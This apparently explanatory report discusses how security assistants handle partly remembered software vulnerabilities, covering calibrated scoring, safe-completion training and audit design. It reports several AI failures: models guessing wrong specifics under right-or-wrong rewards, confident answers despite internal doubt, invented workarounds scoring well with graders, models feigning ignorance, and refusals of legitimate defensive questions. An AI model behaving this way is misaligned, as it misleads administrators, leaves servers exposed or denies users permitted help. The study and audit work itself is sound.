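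It is hard to separate explaining a repair from explaining an attack, because a full explanation of the repair often reveals what was broken. If the administrator needs to know that the change adds a missing login check, the assistant can say so, but it should not describe a request that would exploit the unpatched version. A skilled reader could work that out from the patch, but the description would save a less skilled reader the work.

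### Can the assistant tell which details are doubtful?

A critic could object that the rule requires the model to know which details it remembers correctly, and that a half-remembering model lacks this ability. If the model hedges the wrong details, a fact-by-fact answer could be worse than a general warning, because expressing doubt about one detail implies that the others are sound. For example, the assistant might admit that it doesn't remember the workaround, then confidently but wrongly state that the flaw only lets attackers crash the server. The administrator would have good reason to believe it.

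The ban on reassurance from memory is a partial answer, because it applies however confident the model is. An assistant that remembers 4.1 as the fix only has to notice that this would make the user's version 4.2 safe, and then not say so, even if it has no doubts about 4.1. If the model's sense of its own certainty were useless, the fact-by-fact policy would still reduce the number of exposed servers in the example above from 250 to 100. The ban also covers the mistaken claim about crashes if the assistant would use it to tell the administrator that the update can wait.

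This protection makes the assistant too cautious about old, well-documented flaws. Someone running a version released years after the fix would still have to check the advisory. A developer could relax the ban for flaws disclosed long before the training cutoff, since a flaw's age is usually easier to judge than the accuracy of a detail.

The objection still holds for other details. If the model confuses two Larkfile flaws and confidently describes the wrong one, the administrator may look for signs of the wrong attack. Pointing to the advisory helps only if the administrator reads it. How often models make such confident mistakes depends on how well developers can train them to recognise gaps in their memory.

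## Training the behaviour and auditing it

Since right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing, the obvious remedy is to make wrong answers cost something.

Kalai and colleagues suggest giving the model a confidence threshold, $t$, with each question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points. If the model's chance of being right is $p$, answering earns an average of

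$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

This is above zero only if $p$ is greater than $t$, so answering improves the model's score only when its confidence is above the threshold. A threshold of zero gives ordinary right-or-wrong grading.

With a threshold of 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 3 points. The table applies this to a Larkfile model with somewhat better information than the earlier one.

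| Detail | Confidence | Average score for stating it | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.98 | 0.98 − 0.02 × 3 = 0.92 | State it |
| Class of flaw | 0.90 | 0.90 − 0.10 × 3 = 0.60 | State it |
| Fixed version | 0.60 | 0.60 − 0.40 × 3 = −0.60 | Abstain |

Under right-or-wrong grading, stating the version would have earned 0.60, so the model would have learned to state it.

The grader has to score each detail separately. If it required all three and failed the reply for any error, the model's chance of success would be only about 53% (assuming the three are independent). The model would then do best to say nothing, even about the product.

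### Different penalties for different mistakes

A single threshold penalises false reassurance and false alarms equally. In the earlier example with a two-hour update, telling someone they were safe was worthwhile only with at least 95% confidence, while a warning was worthwhile with as little as 5%. With those figures as thresholds, a wrong "you are safe" loses 19 points and a wrong "treat 4.2 as vulnerable" loses about 0.05. If the model assigns a 25% chance to 4.2 being safe, reassurance would score −14 on average and a warning 0.74.

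Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, agree that the harm a mistake does depends on the context. A made-up meaning for an acronym does less harm than a made-up capacity limit for a lift. But harm is hard to assess, so they recommend stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question itself, even if the number is somewhat arbitrary. They call this an open rubric.

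One experiment tested open rubrics, which state the scoring in the question, on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using 4,326 short factual questions from SimpleQA. It also tested a simple remedy for guessing, in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers differ. When the questions didn't mention scoring, the remedy reduced both errors and accuracy. GPT-5 fell from 49% correct to 42%, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would have rejected the remedy. When the questions stated the scoring, the remedy improved every model's score at every penalty for wrong answers.

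Without the remedy, all four models scored below zero when the penalty for a mistake was 3 or 9 points, so they would have done better by answering "I don't know" to everything. Telling a model the penalty is evidently not enough to make it abstain when it should.

### Training a model to state its confidence

Developers can also use the scoring rule during reinforcement learning, a stage of training that scores the model's answers and adjusts its weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, tried this on a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, using mathematics problems with a randomly chosen threshold for each. It worked poorly, as the model abstained about equally often whatever the threshold, and abstained too much even at a threshold of zero, where wrong answers carry no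 penalty.

It worked better to have the model give an answer and a confidence figure, and let a separate rule withhold the answer if the figure was below the threshold. Averaging the reward over all thresholds then gives nearly the same formula that Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had used:

$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

Here $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $q$ is the stated confidence. The subtracted term is the Brier score, a standard way of grading forecasts.

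Suppose the model's best guess at the fixed version has a 60% chance of being right. If it claims to be certain, it earns 1 when right and −1 when wrong, an average of 0.20. If it states 60%, it earns 0.84 when right and −0.36 when wrong, an average of 0.36, and no other stated probability has a higher average. In general, an honestly stated probability $p$ earns $p^2$ on average, so the model also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

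Damani and colleagues prove both properties and warn that some other scoring rules for forecasts lack the second. With a logarithmic penalty, a model can score higher by giving an obviously wrong answer with zero confidence than by giving its best answer with an honest 50% confidence.

They trained another small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a test whose questions require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one paragraph from a third of the questions and both from another third. A question with one paragraph missing is a little like a partly remembered vulnerability, although the gap is in the supplied text, not in the model's memory. The table includes the calibration error, the average gap between the model's stated confidence and how often it was right.

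| Training | HotpotQA: correct | HotpotQA: calibration error | Six other tests: correct | Six other tests: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond pretraining | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Calibrated reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The calibrated reward almost eliminated the error on familiar questions, with very little loss of accuracy. On unfamiliar tests, the model's confidence was still off by 21 percentage points on average, less than half the error of the model trained on right-or-wrong rewards. A developer who wants a model's confidence about vulnerabilities to be trustworthy should therefore probably include questions about vulnerabilities in its training.

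Wu and colleagues report better transfer of calibration. Their model was trained only on mathematics, but its calibration error on SimpleQA was about the same as that of Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, even though it answered far fewer questions correctly. Training can apparently make a model's confidence more accurate without adding to its factual knowledge.

The researchers also trained a version that gives a complete answer and marks the claims it doubts, which is close to what an assistant should do with a vulnerability it only partly remembers. They measured how much the ratio of right to wrong answers improved when the model could hold back. On hard mathematics problems, the gain was 0.806 on a logarithmic scale when the model withheld whole answers, compared with 0.207 for GPT-5. When it marked single claims, the gain was 0.183, compared with 0.019 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If these are natural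 logarithms, withholding answers multiplied the ratio by about 2.2 and marking claims multiplied it by about 1.2.

One likely reason for the smaller gain is that the training program checked only whether the final answer was right, not which step had gone wrong. This should be less of a problem for vulnerabilities, because a grader with the advisory can check the product, class of flaw, version and workaround separately.

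Researchers are still refining the reward. *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) replaces the Brier score with a signal based on entropy, a measure of how widely a model's probabilities are spread. *RL-ARC* (2026) keeps the Brier score but also uses the confidence the model expresses while reasoning.

Teaching the model the missing facts instead can backfire. Kalai and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Gekhman and others, in which further training on new information at first reduced invented answers and later increased them. New vulnerabilities would also keep appearing after the training ended.

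### Does reasoning training weaken abstention?

Most leading assistants now reason at length before answering, and they learn to do this largely through rewards for correct answers. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested whether this training makes models worse at admitting ignorance. Their benchmark draws on 20 datasets and contains over 35,000 unanswerable questions, such as those with a false premise, a missing fact or an answer that has changed since the model's training.

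Two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary models from which developers had built them, even in mathematics and science. Letting one of them reason for longer made it more accurate on answerable questions but no better, and sometimes worse, at abstaining. The models often expressed doubt in their reasoning and then gave a definite final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly finds that reasoning models have some internal indication of whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it is not.

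For the Larkfile assistant, this would mean reasoning that "4.1 may be from an older advisory" and then telling the user to install 4.1. A user who saw only the final answer would not know the assistant had doubts.

All these models are old, and newer results suggest that the reward causes the fault, not reasoning itself. In the 2026 study by Kalai and colleagues, OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini declined to answer 2.6% of the SimpleQA questions and got 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini, a later reasoning model from the same company, declined 63.2% and got 20.8% wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon's very low rate of invented answers, described earlier, is consistent with this.

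Kirichenko and colleagues also found that a system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, could make both kinds of model abstain more often with little unnecessary abstention. They doubt that it fixes the underlying weakness. But a system prompt takes little effort to add, and a company that builds a security assistant on someone else's model can use one without retraining the model.

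### Grading the answer instead of the refusal

Calibrated rewards address accuracy. Developers need a different reward to teach a model which details to withhold from attackers while still helping defenders.

OpenAI used to train its models to decide whether a request was acceptable, then either comply or refuse. This made them sensitive to wording. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) shows o3 fully answering a neutrally worded request for pyrotechnic details, then refusing a more suspicious-sounding request for the same details. Words like "exploit" also made refusals of legitimate requests more common for the students in the cyber defence competition.

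Safe-completion training, which OpenAI introduced with GPT-5, grades the answer instead. It starts with example answers of three kinds:

- a direct answer to a harmless question
- a high-level answer, without operational detail, where policy restricts the subject but doesn't rule it out
- a refusal that gives a reason and offers an alternative

The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which one grader scores the answer's helpfulness, $h$, from 0 to 1, and another scores its safety, $s$, on the same scale. The reward is $h \times s$, so a dangerous answer gets no reward even if it is helpful, and a bare refusal gets little because it is unhelpful. An answer counts as dangerous if it would make it materially easier to do harm.

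Yuan and colleagues compared the two methods on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, including some about cybersecurity. One comparison used two experimental models that differed only in their safety training. The other used o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, which differ in many ways. GPT-5 Thinking gave safe answers more often than o3, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones.

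Human reviewers who hadn't seen OpenAI's policy then judged answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour.

| | Rated safe | Judged the more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental model, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Experimental model, safe-completion training | 90% | 53% |
| o3 (refusal training) | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking (safe-completion training) | 90% | 56% |

The comparison between experimental models is the better evidence, because nothing else should explain the difference. It shows a large gain in helpfulness and a small one in safety. The automatic graders found one setback, a slight increase in unsafe answers to malicious requests about illicit behaviour, though Yuan and colleagues think those answers were less harmful than the ones they replaced. OpenAI ran the whole study on its own models.

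*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a wider shift in the same direction, from bare refusals to safe and informative answers. Its own method doesn't change which requests are refused, but makes the refusals more constructive.

Safe-completion training suits the draft rule's treatment of exploits, since it rewards a clear refusal that offers help with patching. But Yuan and colleagues describe no separate reward for factual accuracy. The table uses invented scores to show how this omission could cause problems when someone asks for a Larkfile exploit.

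| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A working exploit | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| "I can't help with that" | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| A refusal, with an offer to help patch | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| The same, plus an invented workaround | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

A grader that doesn't have the advisory can't detect that the workaround is fictional, and the last reply looks the most complete. If the grader had the advisory, it could mark that reply down to 0.1. So a developer who wants both behaviours should give the helpfulness grader the published facts, or add a calibrated reward for each detail.

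### Designing an audit

An audit tests whether the training worked. It should cover the partly remembered vulnerability and the three cases that resemble it. Testing each of these four cases with the six kinds of question people ask, from "what is it?" to "write me an exploit", gives 24 combinations.

| Case | Where to find examples | A good reply from memory |
|---|---|---|
| Half-remembered flaw | Disclosed in the months before the cutoff | The facts it holds, with the gaps named |
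| Disclosed after the cutoff | Recent advisories | It has no information about this flaw |
| Reserved identifier | Marked RESERVED, with no advisory anywhere | It has no details for this number |
| Identifier that doesn't exist | Made up, then checked against the CVE List | It doesn't recognise this number |

The audit also needs some old, well-documented flaws as a control. Without them, an assistant that answered "I don't know" to everything would look excellent in three of the four cases. Auditors should run the whole set with and without web search, since only a search can distinguish the last three cases. They should also keep the made-up numbers off public web pages, or later models may learn them as real.

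Half-remembered flaws are the hardest to collect because they differ from model to model. An auditor can ask a model for each fact about a recent flaw twenty times, in separate conversations that allow "I don't know". If the model nearly always gets the product right but rarely the version, the flaw counts as half-remembered. The audit should use new questions, because some flaws will have entered the set only because the model happened to answer worse than usual. If the audit reuses the old questions, the model will seem to improve when its answers return to their usual accuracy.

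With 50 flaws for each combination, the audit has 1,200 questions. If a model invents details 10% of the time, a sample of 50 measures that rate to within about 8 percentage points. Narrowing the margin to 3 points takes about 400 flaws, so it makes sense to concentrate on "am I affected?" and "how do I fix it?", where mistakes leave servers exposed.

### What to measure

No single number can describe the behaviour, because an assistant can do well on most measures by doing badly on another.

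| Measure | What the auditor counts | How an assistant could score well and still be bad |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy per fact | Right answers, separately for product, class, version and workaround | By guessing at everything |
| Invention rate | Wrong specifics, as a share of the cases where it didn't give the right answer | By never answering |
| Calibration | The gap between its confidence and how often it is right | By giving wrong answers and admitting they are probably wrong |
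| False refusals | Legitimate questions it declines to discuss | By answering everything, including requests for exploits |
| Detail beyond what was published | Attack details that appear on no published page | By saying nothing about how attacks work |

Take two fictitious assistants that each answer 100 questions about the fixed versions of half-remembered flaws.

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Invention rate | Total score at a threshold of 0.75 |
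|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 60 | 40 | 0 | 100% | −60 |
| Assistant B | 50 | 10 | 40 | 20% | 20 |

Most administrators would be better off with Assistant B, even though Assistant A would rank first on accuracy. The auditor should also record whether each wrong answer names a version that is too early or too late, because naming one that is too early is worse.

Calibration error can mislead an auditor. In their 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues note that a model could invent every answer, state 0% confidence each time, and have a calibration error of zero. A model that was always right but always stated 0% would have the highest possible error. The auditor can instead ask the same questions at several confidence thresholds and check whether the model abstains more as the penalty for wrong answers rises. This test also works for assistants that never state a percentage.

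To count false refusals, the grader must distinguish refusing to answer from not knowing the answer. An assistant that refuses to name the version that fixed the Larkfile flaw is at fault, but one that says it doesn't know the version may be right. Kirichenko and colleagues count caveats and partial answers as abstention, which suits their purpose but is too broad for this one.

The last measure requires a list of every attack detail in the advisory and the published analyses. The auditor flags any attack detail in the answer that isn't on the list. A flagged detail is either invented or newly worked out. The draft rule forbids both, so the auditor doesn't need to find out which it is or test whether the attack works.

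*Hallucinations at the Firewall* (Woo, 2026), a research plan, proposes two measures that involve people: whether an assistant's apparent confidence helps analysts notice its mistakes, and how the assistant affects the time they take and the critical errors they make. These would test the other measures' assumption that an administrator who reads "I'm not sure which version fixed it" will go and check.

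### Where an audit can go wrong

Training cutoffs are less sharp than the single date a developer announces, because a model's training data contains less about the last few months than about earlier ones. AbstentionBench counts some questions as unanswerable because their answers changed after the latest cutoff among the models it tests, which works only if that date is right. An auditor can plot accuracy by month of disclosure and treat the months over which it falls as a separate group, rather than classifying every vulnerability as before or after the cutoff.

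Advisories can change after publication, so the auditor should save dated copies of each one. Answers that match the old version but not the corrected one should go in a separate category, because better calibration on old facts won't prevent them. It might help if the model routinely said how old its information is.

Some graders reward answers that sound plausible, even if they are wrong. Kalai and colleagues examined the instructions for WildBench, a test that uses a language model to grade chatbot answers. An answer with invented facts can earn 5 or 6 out of 10, while one that doesn't meaningfully help the user earns 3 or 4, and "I don't know" might fall into that lower group. They also cite evidence that language models used as graders sometimes mark long, wrong mathematical answers as correct.

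Graders do much better when they have the facts. In *MonperrusBench*, Monperrus (2026) asked 29 models about his own life, where he could recognise every error. The best automatic judges identified claims known to be invented with an F1 score of 0.93 out of 1, which falls if a judge misses invented claims or flags true ones. An audit of vulnerability answers should likewise give its grader the saved advisory and have a person check a sample.

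Even a fairly good grader can distort a low rate. The judge in AbstentionBench agreed with human labels 88% of the time. If a model abstained on 10% of questions, and the judge mislabelled 12% of both the abstentions and the other responses, the measured abstention rate would be about 20%.

The prompt can matter as much as the model, as in the advisory-writing experiment that gave ChatGPT no option to admit ignorance. When Kalai and colleagues told GPT-5-mini that only correct answers earned credit and that it should guess if unsure, the share of questions it declined fell from 63.2% to 1.5%, and its errors rose from 20.8% to 76.7%. An audit should therefore report results for an ordinary question, one that invites abstention and one that demands an answer. The ordinary question matters most because administrators rarely include scoring rules in their questions.

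A model may also claim not to know something that it does know. OpenAI's 2025 rules allowed this in rare cases, and training that rewards abstention too generously could produce it by accident. To help detect this, Wu and colleagues take the questions a model declined and measure how many it would have answered correctly if it had guessed.

The figures for GPT-5-mini allow a rough version of this. Telling the model to guess changed about 62% of its replies from abstentions to answers, but raised its accuracy by only 5.8 percentage points. If its other answers stayed the same, about 9% of the new guesses were right, so it hadn't known the answer in most of the cases where it had abstained.

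A much higher figure would show that the model could recall more than it disclosed, but not whether it was deliberately withholding the answer or was unsure of it. Auditors should run this check only on protective facts, such as fixed versions and workarounds, which a model has no good reason to withhold. For attack details, the developer is better placed to look inside the model for signals of recognition like those Ferrando and colleagues found.

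### Using disagreement to find an unclear rule

If an assistant fails an audit, the problem may be the rule rather than the training. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) developed a way to find unclear parts of a rulebook.

The researchers started from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, drew random pairs, and had language models write requests in which the two values conflict. In one, a user wants a paragraph promising the board that a move to cloud computing will definitely halve costs, with no caveats. Twelve models from four companies answered each request. Another model rated every answer from 0 (strongly against a value) to 6 (strongly for it), and the standard deviation of the ratings measured how much the models disagreed. Of more than 300,000 requests,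 over 70,000 produced substantial disagreement among most of the models.

Models trained on a clear rule should respond alike. Zhang and colleagues tested this with five OpenAI models and the Model Spec. All five models broke the Spec on 1.1% of requests in a random sample, and on 5.1% of requests where they disagreed strongly. If very different responses all break the rules, the rules may be impossible to satisfy, and Zhang and colleagues did find contradictory principles in the Spec.

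In other cases the answers differed greatly and all of them passed, which suggests that the rules don't determine which answer is better. The three models that judged compliance also disagreed. Each pair agreed about 70% of the time, and overall agreement was 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Much of the disagreement arose because the models interpreted the same words differently.

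The method would probably find a problem in at least one part of the draft rule. Suppose a user runs Larkfile 4.9, and the model remembers that the fix came in either 4.1 or 4.3, so the user would be safe either way. Under the rule, the assistant should share what it remembers, but it must not tell anyone from memory alone that they are safe. Six models might be rated 6, 6, 5, 1, 1 and 0 for how strongly they reassure the user. The standard deviation is about 2.5, well above Zhang and colleagues' cutoff of 1.5. If the same models were asked only what the Larkfile flaw is, their ratings for openness might be 6, 6, 5, 5, 5 and 5, with a standard deviation of about 0.5.

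The developer could then add a sentence to the rule, such as "If every version you think possible is older than the user's, say that they are probably safe and should confirm it in the advisory." That would help people with up-to-date software, but it would also falsely reassure some users when the model is thinking of the wrong flaw. The test shows the developer this trade-off, but somebody has to judge whether it is worthwhile.

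Disagreement between models can also expose false refusals, when one answers a harmless question and another declines. Zhang and colleagues found many unnecessary refusals by comparing two Claude models. Agreement is weaker evidence, since models can share a mistake.

### What outsiders can check

Anyone with access to an assistant can run most of this audit by checking its answers against the public CVE List and vendors' advisories. Outsiders can measure accuracy, count invented details and refusals, compare models, and repeat the test after an update.

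OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) released a set of difficult prompts, written partly by models and reviewed by experts, for checking whether its models follow the Spec. In March 2026 OpenAI added Model Spec Evals, which is designed to cover as many of the Spec's statements as possible with a few examples each. A few examples can reveal that a model ignores a principle about uncertainty, but they are too few to measure how often it makes up the software version in which a recent flaw was fixed.

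Outsiders find it much harder to learn why an assistant failed, because different causes can look the same from outside. OpenAI says a model may depart from the Spec because its training lags behind a change in the rules, accidentally taught the wrong behaviour, or didn't cover the situation. A model may also have given the right answers in training for the wrong reasons.

The Spec also describes only the model, while users deal with a product that may include search, memory and monitoring. If an assistant refuses to answer a question about Larkfile, the model may have declined or a separate filter may have blocked the question. The same model may also behave differently when a company runs it through the company's own software, so auditors should record the product, the settings and the date.

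Without the training data, outsiders can't tell whether a model invented a version number or repeated one from a bad source. They also can't see which rewards the developer used or count false refusals in real conversations, where questions are messier than those in test sets. Researchers can examine a model's internal signals if its weights are public, but the weights of most leading assistants aren't.

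Developers could close some of these gaps without revealing their training data. They could publish how much training text came from each of the last months before the cutoff, say whether a refusal came from the model or a filter, and report how often their assistants decline questions about public flaws. An independent auditor under a confidentiality agreement could check a sample of answers against the training documents to find out how many wrong versions came from those documents and how many the model made up.
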